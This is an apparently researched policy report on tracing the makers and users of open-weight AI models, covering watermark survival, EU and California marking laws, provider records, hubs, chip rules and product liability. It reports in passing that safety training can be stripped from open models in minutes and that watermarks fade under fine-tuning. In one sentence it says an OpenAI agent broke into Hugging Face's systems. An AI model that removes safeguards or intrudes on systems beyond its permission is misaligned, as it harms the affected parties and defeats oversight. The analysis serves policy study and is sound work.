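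The test for an image watermark counts how many bits match the watermark's message. If the message has 48 bits, an unmarked picture should match about 24 of them by chance. Only about one unmarked picture in three million would match 41 or more.

### Do the marks survive fine-tuning?

Watermarks in a model's weights usually survive quantisation but often fade when someone fine-tunes the model. In *Towards Watermarking of Open-Source LLMs*, Gloaguen, Jovanović and colleagues (2025) tested several kinds of text watermark on Llama 2 7B and concluded that none was durable. The table gives their results for a distilled green-list watermark, which the detector found in 99% of texts before anyone changed the model. It also includes results from Bakshi and colleagues for the same model and from *OpenMarkX* (2025) for Llama 3 8B.

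| Change to the marked model | Source | False-alarm rate | Marked texts still detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights stored at 4 bits | Gloaguen and colleagues | 5% | 98% |
| LoRA on web text, 2,500 steps | Gloaguen and colleagues | 5% | 52% |
| Fine-tuning of all weights on web text, 500 steps | Gloaguen and colleagues | 5% | 35% |
| Fine-tuning on instructions, tested on news text | Bakshi and colleagues | 1% | 100% |
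| Fine-tuning on instructions, tested on answers to instructions | Bakshi and colleagues | 1% | 70% |
| Fine-tuning on instructions, 300 steps | *OpenMarkX* | 1% | 54% |
| Fine-tuning on instructions, 1,500 steps | *OpenMarkX* | 1% | 17% |

The rows can't be ranked against each other because the studies used different amounts of training and different false-alarm rates. But Bakshi and colleagues' two results can be compared, since they come from the same fine-tuned model. The gap between them shows that fine-tuning weakens the mark fastest in the kind of text the new training data contains. Someone who fine-tunes a model on fraudulent emails would therefore weaken the mark most in fraudulent emails, even without trying to remove it.

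Merging weakens marks too. When Gloaguen and colleagues merged the marked model in equal parts with the unmarked original, detection fell to 50%. Using more marked text in the distillation helps somewhat. When they used about 9 billion marked tokens instead of 40 million on a much smaller model, detection after 2,500 steps of fine-tuning on web text rose from 73% to 84%. Doing the same for a large model would be expensive.

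Whether an image watermark survives changes to the model depends on which part of the model carries it. *Learning to Watermark in the Latent Space of Generative Models* (2026) reports an experiment that put the mark in the generator, the part people usually fine-tune. After LoRA training on 50 unmarked pictures, the extractor read 70% of the bits correctly from one model and 65% from another, while guessing would get 50%. In a 48-bit message, 65% is 31 bits, and about 3% of unmarked pictures would match that many by chance. One picture would then be weak evidence, though an investigator with dozens from the same source could still detect the mark. Changes to the generator don't affect a mark in the decoder, but a user can replace the decoder if a compatible unmarked one is available.

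Similarly, according to the AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, people can get around marks and lineage tests with some effort, but both could still be useful, much like fingerprints in criminal investigations.

Unlike a fingerprint, a watermark in a public model doesn't identify one person, because everyone who downloads the file gets the same mark. If Meta had marked Llama 2 before release and the mark had survived, the household app's dangerous answer would be traceable to Meta but not to the hobbyist.

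A developer could give each recipient a differently marked copy. *Secure and Robust Watermarking for AI-generated Images* (2025), a survey, describes a method that puts a different message in each user's images without fine-tuning the model for each one. Marked copies would suit a limited release like the first LLaMA, which went only to approved researchers, because a leaked copy could be traced to its original recipient. For a public download, every copy would have its own hash and need its own signature, and the mark would lead only to the account that downloaded the file.

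### Who has to mark AI content?

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has required providers of systems that generate text, images, audio or video to mark the output so that software can recognise it as AI-made. Companies that ignore the rules risk the same maximum fine as providers of general-purpose models, according to figures in Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). More than 180 organisations have signed a voluntary code of practice on how to comply.

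Systems that were on the market before August had until 2 December to add the marks. Yicai's *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (2026), citing the law firm Morgan Lewis, notes that this grace period did not cover deployers, the organisations and people who use an AI system professionally. Deployers have had to label deepfakes since August.

The marking duty applies to AI systems, not models, and the Act doesn't lift it for open-source systems. So a company that publishes only weights probably doesn't have to mark anything. One of the Act's recitals mentions that developers can build marks into the model itself, which would help the firms that use it, but doesn't require them to.

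In the household-app example, the duty falls on the firm. It runs the model on its own machines, so it can use the ordinary green-list method without changing the weights. The hobbyist and the second user, who posted only model files, probably have no duty. Someone who runs a model at home for fun has no duty either, because the Act's definition of deployer excludes personal, non-professional users. A professional fraudster may well count as a deployer but is unlikely to label a fake invoice as AI-generated.

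Article 50 requires a mark that lets software tell the content is AI-made. Even when everyone complies, the mark doesn't have to show which model made it.

California's AI Transparency Act, which lawmakers amended in 2025, requires more detail from fewer companies. It took effect on the same day as Article 50 and applies to generative AI systems that have more than a million monthly users and are accessible in California. The companies that make these systems must put a hidden disclosure in images, video and audio, but not text, stating the company's name, the system and its version, the time of creation and a unique identifier. They must also offer the public a free detection tool, which may not reveal personal information about whoever made the content. An investigator who wants the user's name would have to take the identifier to the company, which may not have kept a matching record.

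The act addresses systems that others have altered. A company that licenses its system must require the licensee, by contract, to keep the disclosure working. If the company learns that a licensee has disabled the disclosure, it must revoke the licence within 96 hours, and the licensee must then stop using the system. These rules suit business customers with signed contracts but would do little about someone who downloaded the weights under a pseudonym.

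From 1 January 2027, the act also bars websites that offer models for download from knowingly making available a system that lacks the disclosures. The word "knowingly" limits this duty, because the operator of a hub with three million repositories will not know how most of them affect a hidden mark.

### Accounts, logs and home computers

If the content carries no usable mark, investigators need someone's records. What exists depends on where the model ran.

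| Where the model ran | Who holds records | What they can show |
|---|---|---|
| A closed service | The developer | The account, payments, and any prompts and answers the developer stored |
| A hosting company that offers open models | The hosting company | The account, payments, and perhaps prompts and answers |
| Rented graphics cards | The rental company | The account and payments, but usually not the prompts |
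| The user's own computer | Nobody else | Only what the computer itself has saved |

CBS News gives an example of the first kind. When Anthropic found that people had used Claude in ways that could support biological weapons development, it could ban the accounts and report them.

Hosting companies that serve open models may watch less closely. *Responding to the Risks of Open-Weight AI Models*, a September 2026 analysis by George Balston for the Royal United Services Institute, a London defence think tank, reviews the published documentation of five such companies. None documented a mandatory safety filter on every prompt and answer. A criminal can try different companies serving the same model until one asks few questions, though even that company probably has a payment record.

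Someone who runs a model at home leaves no provider account to trace. For the largest open models, though, RUSI estimates that suitable hardware costs about £220,000 to £260,000, or at least £31,000 a month to rent, which is too expensive for most criminals. Small models need only a gaming graphics card, and their built-in refusals are not much of an obstacle. RUSI cites researchers who removed the safety training from Meta's Llama 3 8B in about five minutes for under a dollar.

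People who run a model at home can still leave evidence in the files they make. Popular free programs for running Stable Diffusion save the prompt, the settings and a short hash of the model file inside each picture by default. An investigator with the original picture could look up the hash on a model hub and find the exact version of the model, which is more detail than most watermarks contain. But users can turn this feature off, and many social networks delete the data when someone uploads a picture.

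### What British investigators can demand

RUSI argues that the UK should clarify how its investigatory powers apply to open-weight models before criminals routinely use such models. The main law, the Investigatory Powers Act 2016, lets police and intelligence agencies obtain records of who communicated with whom from telecommunications operators. With a warrant, they can also intercept messages or hack devices. The Act's broad definition of an operator could arguably cover a company that hosts a chatbot, but Parliament wrote it years before such services were common.

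Police can also ask a judge to order a company to hand over evidence, and since 2022 an agreement with the United States has let British authorities send such orders directly to American companies in serious cases. These orders only help if a company has records. When a suspect runs a model on their own computer, police can seize or hack the machine, but they must already know whose it is.

How urgent this problem is depends on how many criminals use open models. RUSI finds that most documented criminal activity has so far used closed models. Its examples include a scam network in Cambodia that used ChatGPT for investment and romance fraud. OpenAI reported disrupting the network in July 2026.

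Documented cases are an incomplete record because much of the evidence comes from AI companies, which can see only their own customers. The law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI threat intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* makes this point about Anthropic's figures and warns that skilled attackers may choose open models to avoid being watched. Police records don't fill the gap yet. Lancaster University's *UK law enforcement inadequately equipped to tackle AI-enabled crime* describes a proposal for a taskforce that would collect data on criminal use of AI from police forces across the UK.

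Two months after RUSI's analysis, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" since September in AI-assisted cyberattacks. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, quotes the agency's explanation that attackers combined widely available attack software with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". The agency did not say how many attacks used each. Resellers pass on access to closed models, so the developer's logs would lead to the reseller or to a stolen account.

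The NCSC's report suggests that the balance could change quickly, at least in hacking. It doesn't contradict RUSI's finding, which concerned earlier cases and crime in general. Fraud may be different from hacking. In February 2026, the AI Security Institute published tests of 14 language models. Text models gave little practical help with fraud, though "uncensored" open-weight models posed a higher risk than closed ones (MLex's *UK testing finds text-based AI models offer little help for fraud, cybercrime* (2026)).

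Hackers who run the model themselves still need computers that connect to their targets. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Shares Guidance to Tackle Agentic Threat From ARTEX-Like Tools* reports that the security company Infrawatch has found automated attack software on 8,105 internet-connected machines. Some may belong to legitimate security testers. Investigators can trace the others to an internet address and the company that rents out the server, whichever model the attacker chose.

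### Tools that make fake nudes

Nudification tools, many of which adapt open-weight image models, turn an ordinary photograph of a real person into a fake nude. Since 2 December 2026, the AI Act has banned AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexually explicit content without the subject's consent. The fine for a prohibited practice is up to 35 million euros or 7% of worldwide turnover, and an open-source licence is no defence. It is less clear whether the ban covers someone who uploads only an adapter for making such images, since an adapter is not a finished system.

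British law mostly targets the people who use the tools. In England and Wales, sharing a faked intimate image of an adult without consent has been a crime since January 2024. Creating one, or asking someone else to, became a crime in February 2026. Prosecutors don't have to prove which model made the picture, so police can start with the account that shared it. In December 2025 the government said it would also ban creating and supplying the tools.

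Harmful content is fairly easy to deal with when the model's operator is known. After a public outcry in January 2026 over sexual images made with Grok, the chatbot on X, the British government pressed X into blocking the feature in the UK, according to RUSI's *Tech Dependencies Undermine UK National Security*. American politicians and X's owner, Elon Musk, attacked the UK over the affair, but the government already knew which company to contact.

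In August 2024, San Francisco's City Attorney sued the operators of 16 nudification websites that had received more than 200 million visits in six months. The complaint named five companies and one man. It listed the other operators as "Does", the placeholder name in American lawsuits for defendants the plaintiff hasn't yet identified. California lets a plaintiff sue on that basis, demand customer records from web hosts, domain sellers and payment firms, and add the real names later. Most of the named defendants were companies registered in places such as New Mexico, Estonia and the UK. A site that takes card payments generally needs a company behind it, and that company appears in a public register. In June 2025, one of the named companies, Briver, agreed to pay $100,000, and the city said that ten of the sites had shut down or become inaccessible in California.

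Journalists also used payments to trace ClothOff, one of the best-known of these tools, whose operators had disguised their voices in interviews. In February 2024 The Guardian reported that customers' money had gone through a London company that claimed to sell products for architects, and that the trail led to people in Belarus. In October 2025 a teenager in New Jersey, whose classmates had used the tool on her photographs, sued the company behind it, which is registered in the British Virgin Islands. Although the company had been identified, her lawyers were reportedly still trying to deliver the papers months later.

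Microsoft identified some defendants from their reaction to its lawsuit. In December 2024 it sued ten unnamed people, accusing them of using stolen customer keys to enter its AI service and of selling others a way to make banned images, including sexual images of celebrities. Microsoft's records had revealed the stolen keys, but those keys belonged to innocent customers. After a court let Microsoft seize a website the group relied on, members argued in their chat channels about who the defendants were, and some wrote to Microsoft's lawyers to blame one another. In February 2025 Microsoft named four people, in Iran, the UK, Hong Kong and Vietnam.

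None of these routes exists when someone makes the images at home and sells nothing. In May 2024, US prosecutors charged a Wisconsin man with using Stable Diffusion to make sexual images of children. They had found him because Instagram reported his account, which they said he had used to send such images to a 15-year-old boy. Investigators found the evidence of which model he had used on his laptop, after they had identified him.

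## If the maker cannot be found, whom can regulators act through?

When nobody can find a model's maker, regulators can act through the companies that host the model, rent out computers to run it, process payments for it or build it into a product. Hubs, cloud companies and payment firms can each block one route to a model, but people can usually find another. A firm that sells a product built on the model is easier to hold to account. From 9 December 2026, a new EU law will let the customer in the household-app example claim compensation from the firm without knowing where the model came from.

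### Withdrawn models that came back

In April 2024 Microsoft researchers released WizardLM-2, whose largest version was a fine-tuned Mixtral 8x22B, a model from the French company Mistral. Within hours Microsoft deleted it from Hugging Face and GitHub. The developers apologized, writing that they had "accidentally missed" required toxicity testing, according to Android Authority. By then several people had downloaded the model and posted it again on both sites, according to 404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn’t Get a Safety Test*.

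OctoAI, a company that hosted open models, put WizardLM-2 online just before Microsoft withdrew it. OctoAI's *Toxicity test results for WizardLM 2 8x22B* explains that the company listed the model as "mixtral-8x22b-finetuned" because it planned to swap in better versions later. Since that label mentions neither Microsoft nor WizardLM, a customer's records might show only that some version of Mixtral wrote the answers.

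The American company Runway removed its page for Stable Diffusion 1.5, a 2022 image generator, and the Hugging Face user muhammad-mujtaba-ai dates the removal to August 2024. IEEE Spectrum describes the model as particularly implicated in the production of child sexual abuse images. Comfy-Org hosts an archive copy on Hugging Face under the title *Stable Diffusion v1.5*. One file there has the same hash as Runway's original, so anyone can confirm that it is the model Runway took down. The page also offers a converted version with a different hash.

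A Microsoft image model, Mage-Flow, also disappeared from Hugging Face in the summer of 2026, and the user M-vdBerg then uploaded a copy downloaded around 30 July. On the new page, *Mage-Flow*, M-vdBerg disclaims any link with Microsoft, offers no safety review and promises to remove the copy if a rights holder asks. M-vdBerg kept Microsoft's model card and published hashes of the files, but did not fill in the template's field for the exact version of Microsoft's original. Microsoft released the model under the permissive MIT licence, so the company may not have a legal right to insist on removal.

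Withdrawing a model can make tracing harder, because the maker's page disappears while the copies stay. A derivative's model card that names Runway's page as its base now points to a page that no longer exists.

### Model hubs

A hub can suspend the uploader's account and delete the model's page, which stops new downloads from that page. It has the uploader's email address and probably some IP addresses. It knows much less about who downloads a model, since people can download ordinary models from Hugging Face without an account.

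Owners can collect more information by "gating" a model, so that people must log in, share contact details and accept terms before downloading it. Microsoft has carried these gates over to its own cloud service since January 2026, according to *Unlocking Hugging Face Gated Models in Microsoft Foundry* (vaidyas, 2026). An owner who withdraws a gated model can at least write to everyone who got it directly. Such a message would not have reached the firm with the household app, which downloaded a copy of a copy.

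In the EU, a hub's main duties come from the Digital Services Act, the law on online platforms. The AI Act doesn't make a hub the provider of models that others upload. Under the Digital Services Act, a hub can be liable for illegal material that users upload only if it knows about the material and fails to remove it quickly. It must let people report such material but need not search for it. Authorities can order it to hand over information about a user, but only information it already has. Platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must also assess and reduce the risks their services create. Hugging Face has more than 18 million users worldwide, according to *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face* (Huang, 2026). The EU's count includes visitors without accounts, so the two figures are not directly comparable.

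*Moderating Model Marketplaces* (Gorwa and Veale, 2023) argues that models are unusually hard for platforms to govern because they are open-ended tools that can also contain content. A hub can check an uploaded film against the law, but most of what a model will produce depends on users' prompts. The hobbyist's version of Llama 2 is probably not illegal to host just because it gave one dangerous answer. If the regulator complained, the hub could remove the model under its own terms but might have no legal duty to do so.

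Hubs have used that discretion unevenly. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Removes Singing AI Models of Xi Jinping* reports that Hugging Face removed models that imitated the Chinese president's singing voice but left up similar ones of Joe Biden. A Hugging Face co-founder justified one removal partly by saying that the terms of separate software underlying the model ruled out political uses. Hubs also get caught in ownership disputes. Stability AI asked Hugging Face to remove Runway's Stable Diffusion 1.5, claiming that the release leaked Stability's intellectual property. Hugging Face wrote in *Legal issue(s)* that it didn't know what the two companies had agreed. It flagged the page as disputed and asked both to explain themselves in public. Stability later withdrew the request.

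Hugging Face, the largest model hub, will belong to NVIDIA if regulators approve the sale (Engadget's *NVIDIA is buying Hugging Face for $12.93 billion*). When NVIDIA announced the purchase in September 2026, its chief executive, Jensen Huang, promised that the hub would stay open to models from every builder. NVIDIA could afford far more moderators than a start-up and would be easier to fine. It also needs US export licences to sell many of its chips abroad, which could give Washington influence over what the hub carries.

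### Cloud companies

A cloud company that only rents out graphics cards usually can't see which model runs on them, but it knows which customers are paying and how much computing power they use, and it can cut off their access.

The US rule on remote access, in force since 19 November 2026, makes some of these companies find out who their customers are. The Commerce Department already restricted exports of advanced chips to companies based in China and certain other countries, but those companies could rent the same chips in data centres elsewhere. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), the department had advised that renting out computing capacity was not an export. A supplier now needs a licence if it knows its chips are going to a data centre that will give such a company more than a set amount of computing power. Jones Day's *United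 States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) notes that "knowledge" includes being aware of a high probability that this will happen.

The rule also covers chips already installed abroad if a data centre starts using them this way. Data centres that were already serving such customers have 90 days to get a licence. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that suppliers must get and keep records of a data centre's customer checks, including who owns the customers. If the data centre can't or won't provide enough information, the supplier must resolve the problem before shipping.

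The limit is 12 million units of "total processing performance", which multiplies a chip's speed by the number of bits it works with. An H100 counts for roughly 16,000 units. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts the limit at about 750 H100s.

This limit is far above what small producers need. At half their peak speed, 750 H100s would finish the hobbyist's fine-tuning job in about six minutes. They could complete a training run the size of Kimi K2.5's, by Epoch AI's estimate of its compute, in about six months. The limit applies to one data centre or a group of them that shares work, so a company could also stay below it by renting in several unconnected places, though it would struggle to split one large training run between them.

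The checks concern where a customer's owners are based, so they would show nothing about a European hobbyist. The rule also may not survive in its present form. WilmerHale points out that the Commerce Department had backed a bill to give it power over remote access, apparently because it thought it lacked that power. The department is taking comments until 19 January 2027.

### App stores and payment firms

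App stores know much more about the people they deal with. Under the Digital Services Act, a store that lets consumers buy from traders must collect each trader's name, address, identity document, payment account and any company registration number, and make a reasonable effort to check this information. If the firm sold its household app this way, the store could immediately identify the firm and stop new downloads of the app.

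An app store probably doesn't know which model a firm's app uses. If the app sends each question to the firm's server, the store's reviewers see only the answers, and the firm can change the model without submitting a new version. A firm removed from the store can still offer the same service on a website.

Laws against money laundering require payment firms to check the identity of the businesses they serve. Payment firms can also force changes that no law requires. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* reports that in May 2025 Civitai, a hub for image models, announced under pressure from payment processors that it would ban models that imitate real people. Regulators had not stopped Civitai from hosting them. But payment processors answer to their shareholders and the card networks, and a developer whose lawful model is removed under such pressure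 may have nobody to appeal to.

*Monet* (Wang, Xu and Lin, 2026) studied image models advertised for purposes that hubs prohibit or restrict, and traced 668 of them to one campaign across three sites, which sold custom-made models and had completed 914 commissions. Payment records could identify the people behind such a business, but not hobbyists who give their models away.

### The firm that sells the product

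A firm that builds a model into a product can test it, refuse to use it, filter its answers or replace it. Law firms now advise companies to check a model's origin first. Cooley's *Unlocking the Weights* recommends looking into the source and licensing history of any downloaded weights, especially modified ones, and warns that companies running open-weight models themselves may have no promise from the maker to cover their losses.

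The European Union's Product Liability Directive (*Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council*, 2024) makes that advice more urgent. It applies, through national laws, to products placed on the market after 8 December 2026. It treats software, including AI systems, as a product and makes manufacturers liable for defects even if they were not careless. A claimant must prove the defect, the damage and the link between them. The Directive covers injury, including medically recognised psychological harm, as well as damage to property and loss of personal data, but losing money to a scam is not enough by itself.

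Suppose the firm launches its household app in January 2027 and the customer breathes in the gas that month. The firm sells the app under its own name, so it is the manufacturer. It can't reduce its liability to the customer by blaming the hobbyist or exclude it through its terms of service. The table also includes an online shop that resells the app.

| Party | Position under the Directive | Liable to the customer? |
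|---|---|---|
| Meta | Maker of a component | Probably not, if the fault arose after it released Llama 2 |
| The hobbyist | Modified a component and gave it away | No, if the upload was not commercial |
| The second user | Compressed a component and gave it away | No, if the upload was not commercial |
| The firm | Manufacturer of the app | Yes |
| The online shop | Distributor | Only if it can't name a responsible company or its supplier in time |

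The Directive excludes free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. Llama 2's licence restricts how people may use it, so a derivative may not count as open-source software. The hobbyist would still have a defence, because someone who supplies a product outside a commercial activity doesn't place it on the market. The Directive's recitals, or explanatory notes, add that a company that builds such software into its product can be liable for the software's defects, while the person who wrote the software is not.

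The position would change if the hobbyist charged for the model, because anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the manufacturer's control and then supplies it commercially counts as its manufacturer. Unless product-safety law sets its own threshold, a modification is substantial when it changes the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the maker's risk assessment did not foresee, and creates or increases a hazard. Removing a model's refusals could well qualify, even if it took very little compute. Courts will have to decide whether the AI Act's one-third rule affects this.

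If a manufacturer is outside the EU, the importer and the manufacturer's authorised representative in the EU are liable alongside it, and the importer can't avoid liability by naming the manufacturer. A distributor, such as an online shop, is liable only when the customer can't identify any of these parties in the EU. The customer can ask the shop to name one of them, or the distributor that supplied it, and the shop can avoid liability by answering within one month. If it names a supplier, the customer can ask that supplier the same question. A distributor that kept no records may therefore have to pay.

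An app store or other online marketplace falls under the same one-month rule only if an average consumer would think that it, or someone under its control, was supplying the product. A hub that hosts free models is even less likely to be liable, because under the recitals, posting free software on an open repository doesn't count as putting it on the market unless it is done commercially.

The customer doesn't need to know the model's lineage. A court can order the firm to disclose relevant evidence it has, and must presume that the app was defective if the firm refuses. If a defect is still too technical for the customer to prove, the customer only has to show that one was likely. So not knowing which model it uses does little to protect the firm, which also loses its best chance of recovering the compensation from someone else.

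The firm's best defence may be that its app only gave information. The new Directive's recitals exclude information as such, like the contents of an e-book. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice held, under the previous directive, that an Austrian newspaper was not a defective product even though its column wrongly told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for hours instead of minutes. That case resembles the one about the cleaning products. But the new Directive expressly covers AI systems, and the app composes each answer by running software, so the customer probably has the stronger argument.

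The firm can sue others who are liable for the same damage, but the hobbyist probably isn't one of them. If the firm goes bankrupt, the customer may get nothing, because the Directive allows member states to set up compensation schemes but doesn't require them to. A judgment against a seller outside the EU is also hard to enforce if the seller has no importer or representative there.

### Registers and identity checks

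Regulators could require hubs to verify the identity of everyone who uploads a model. The hubs could show the public only pseudonyms and disclose a name when a court ordered them to. In the household-app example, this would probably have given officials the hobbyist's name within weeks.

The uploader may not be the maker, though. A check on M-vdBerg would identify the person who saved a copy of Mage-Flow, not anyone who trained it. New checks also would not identify the people who posted most of the three million models already on Hugging Face, unless the hub required every existing account holder to verify their identity or leave.

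People who make models about politicians, or models their governments dislike, have reasons not to hand over a passport. Researchers publish models with the refusals removed in order to study them, and some might stop if police could request a file with their names. The file would also be a target for intruders, given that an OpenAI agent broke into Hugging Face's own systems in 2026. Identity checks would hardly burden a large company, but they might deter a student who wants to share a first model.

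Access checks could apply only to a model's dangerous abilities. De Gregorio (2025), in *Mitigating Cyber Risk in the Age of Open-Weight LLMs*, proposes testing models for specific skills, such as reliably writing code that exploits serious software flaws. The general weights would stay open, but people might have to prove their identity to get the sensitive parts. De Gregorio concedes that this is technically difficult. Nobody has shown that a developer can separate such a skill from a model and restrict access to it while the rest works normally. A single approved user could also leak the restricted part, as someone leaked the first LLaMA.

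A register of files would intrude less on privacy than a register of people. Hubs could share a list of the hashes of models that contain or produce illegal material, and block any upload that matches. This would catch exact copies, such as the archived file of Stable Diffusion 1.5, but miss the converted version on the same page. Hubs would therefore also need lineage tests, run only on suspicious uploads to keep false alarms manageable. Someone would also have to decide which models go on the list, because if makers could add any model they regretted releasing, researchers would be unable to repeat earlier experiments that used it.

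### Where banned models go

Critics of pressure on large hubs say it drives models to places with fewer rules, and Civitai's recent history supports them. The site tightened its content policy on 23 April 2025. Wang and colleagues found that many of the models they studied moved the next day to CivArchive, which publishes no content policy. When Civitai then announced its ban on models of real people, users organised on the chat service Discord to save them and re-uploaded more than 5,000 to Hugging Face.

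The models that moved to Hugging Face were now hosted by a larger, better-known company whose rules already prohibited sexual content made without consent. *Video Deepfake Abuse* (2025) reports that some stayed up for nearly five months despite several removal requests. Hugging Face could have fixed that by enforcing its rules better, so this part of the episode is a weak argument against pressuring hubs.

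CivArchive is a better example for the critics. Wang and colleagues collected 23,947 models from eight hubs and found that 11.99% of them, about 2,900, were still available after their original site had banned them. This doesn't show how often bans fail, because a search of live pages can't count the models that disappeared. It also doesn't show how many users followed a model to another site, and fewer people may use a model once it is off the site where they usually look.

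The total of 23,947 also combines very different models, because Wang and colleagues counted any model that advertised something at least one of seven hubs bans or restricts. Some 17,499 offered sexualised poses or camera angles, which are legal in many countries, while 1,105 involved minors in sexual contexts. Regulators who pressed hubs to remove all 23,947 would push many lawful users towards sites like CivArchive, and might give such sites the audience they need to survive. Pressure limited to the models involving minors would have wide support, and hubs could share hashes of those models with little argument over what belongs on the list.

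CivArchive mostly lists descriptions and links, while other sites store the model files. If the archive ignores a request, regulators can go to the company that stores the file. They can't do this when users share files directly with each other, as they did with the first LLaMA, because then no company holds a copy to delete.

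## Should the release of capable weights be restricted?

The case for restricting release is good for the few models that would give attackers abilities they can't get elsewhere, but weak for small models like the one in the household app. None of the main proposals would ban all open-weight models. The proposals' supporters disagree mostly about who should decide whether a model is dangerous, what evidence should count, and whether a limit in one country achieves much while developers elsewhere keep publishing.

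### Why act before release?

Before publishing a model, a developer can test it, delay it, release a weaker version or withhold it. Once the weights are out, nobody can recall them, as Microsoft found with WizardLM-2, and nobody supervises what people do to their copies. If someone uses a copy to cause harm, officials may never find out who it was. A regulator's last chance to reach both a known company and every copy of its model is therefore just before release.

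The refusals a developer trains into a model don't change this, because they can be removed. Altered versions of Meta's and Google's models gave dangerous answers in tests by the Financial Times and the safety group Alice, according to The Irish Times' *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes* (2026).

Mistakenly withholding a model is also easier to correct than mistakenly releasing one, because officials can release a harmless model later but can't recall a dangerous one. Delay still hurts developers. Open models trail closed ones by about four months on average, and Hugging Face finds that interest in a new model lasts about six weeks, so a developer that waits four months for a test result may end up with a model nobody wants.

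Companies mostly decide for themselves whether to release a model's weights, and they do so inconsistently. Özcan and colleagues compare two models from 2025. Anthropic judged that its closed Opus 4 might help people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. DeepSeek let anyone download its updated R1, which scored higher than Opus 4 on general benchmarks. Those benchmarks don't measure help with weapons, so R1 may have been less dangerous, but no shared test existed to compare the two models' risks. Meta's rules bar the company from releasing a model with "catastrophic" risks unless it can reduce them sufficiently, yet Özcan and colleagues found no public assessment of Llama 4 against those rules.

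### What each side proposes

In July 2026, reports that US officials might ban Chinese open-weight models set off a public argument. On 24 July, NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, shared an open letter against such restrictions, according to Fortune (2026). NVIDIA's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) lists 25 signatories, including Meta, Microsoft, Hugging Face, Mozilla and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. By early August there were 235, including Amazon and OpenAI, according to Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026).

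The signatories concede that modified versions of open models are "difficult to trace or reverse", but they still oppose prohibition. They write that closed models can also fail or be misused in ways outsiders can't see, and that open ones let many more people look for faults. They want safety rules "tied to real and demonstrated harms", along with more computing power for start-ups and researchers. Waiting for demonstrated harms is the weak point, because by then thousands of people may have copies of the model, and the letter proposes no remedy for that.

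A few days later Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, set out the company's position in a post. He rejects a ban on open-weight models and calls those without dangerous capabilities a public good. He wants the US to stop selling advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China, to crack down on large-scale distillation of American models, and to require safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. The tests would cover hacking, biology and alignment (whether a model reliably does what its makers intend). Weaker models from start-ups and universities would be exempt.

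Only the third measure directly concerns release. Amodei worries most that an authoritarian government will build the strongest models and use them for war and repression, and that worry applies whether or not anyone publishes the weights. A ban on American companies using Chinese models wouldn't stop criminals, since, as Amodei points out, criminals are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses.

Özcan and colleagues propose that the safer a developer can show a model to be, the more widely it should be released. Most models would stay open to everyone. If a model exceeded a set danger threshold but was useful to science, the developer would let only approved researchers download the weights, much as the UK Biobank shares its medical data. Other people could experiment with the model in a closed environment (a sandbox) without getting the weights. Özcan and colleagues accept that some future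 models may be too dangerous for any of these arrangements. The scheme depends on thresholds that government AI safety institutes would set, but no common ones exist yet.

MacCarthy, a Georgetown University academic, opposes banning open models as a class but wants safety reviews with consequences, including a ban on any model that fails. He would enforce the ban through hubs such as Hugging Face and cloud companies such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Critics say a ban would stop only law-abiding users. MacCarthy replies that people say the same about gun control, but that governments still ban guns and save lives by doing so.

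The comparison is only partly fair, because a smuggler has to move every gun across a border, while one person with a copy of a model can supply everyone else for almost nothing. But the ban doesn't have to stop everyone for MacCarthy's argument to work. If ordinary companies and casual users lose access to a dangerous model, fewer people will have it, even if determined criminals still do.

The proposal from Congress is based on a model's origin. On 20 November 2026 Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, the Republican chairs of the House committees on Homeland Security and on the Chinese Communist Party, published a report on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026). The committees investigated for seven months and questioned Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, the maker of Cursor. The chairs compare the models to telephone equipment from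 the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE, which American carriers kept buying after official warnings because it was cheap and worked. Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to replace it.

According to Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems*, the chairs make 12 recommendations. They want to prohibit Chinese models in federal systems and federal contract work, remove them from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure, and stop companies from spending federal cybersecurity grants on them. These measures would limit where the models are used, but Chinese companies could still publish any model and American households could still download it.

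In *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War*, Uren (2026) finds the report vague about what could go wrong for a company using these models. The chairs warn that ordinary security tests may miss problems, but that is true of any AI system. DoorDash told the committees that it treats a model's inputs, outputs and proposed actions as untrusted and checks the files' hashes. Uren thinks the more serious danger is that American companies will come to depend on Chinese models because they are good enough and much cheaper, and that the best remedy is a strong American alternative.

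Another bill in Congress, the Open-Source AI Leadership Act, takes up that remedy and passed a House subcommittee on 1 September. It would direct the Commerce Department to identify what holds back American open models and to publish comparisons with leading models from countries the US regards as adversaries, according to *Rep. Gabe Evans’ Open-Source AI Leadership Act Passes Energy & Commerce Subcommittee* (Office of Rep. Gabe Evans, 2026). The department would also have to assess the foreign models' safeguards against misuse and whether those models could help someone make weapons. None of the measures Evans's office lists would restrict the release of models.

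### Who gains from which rule

Almost everyone in this dispute has money at stake. NVIDIA sells chips to people who run open models and is buying the largest hub for such models. Microsoft and Amazon rent out computers to run them on. Investors such as Andreessen Horowitz back start-ups that would pay closed companies for every request if open models weren't available. The price difference is large for businesses that buy access. Uren cites the House report's finding that American models can cost up to 30 times as much per token as Chinese ones.

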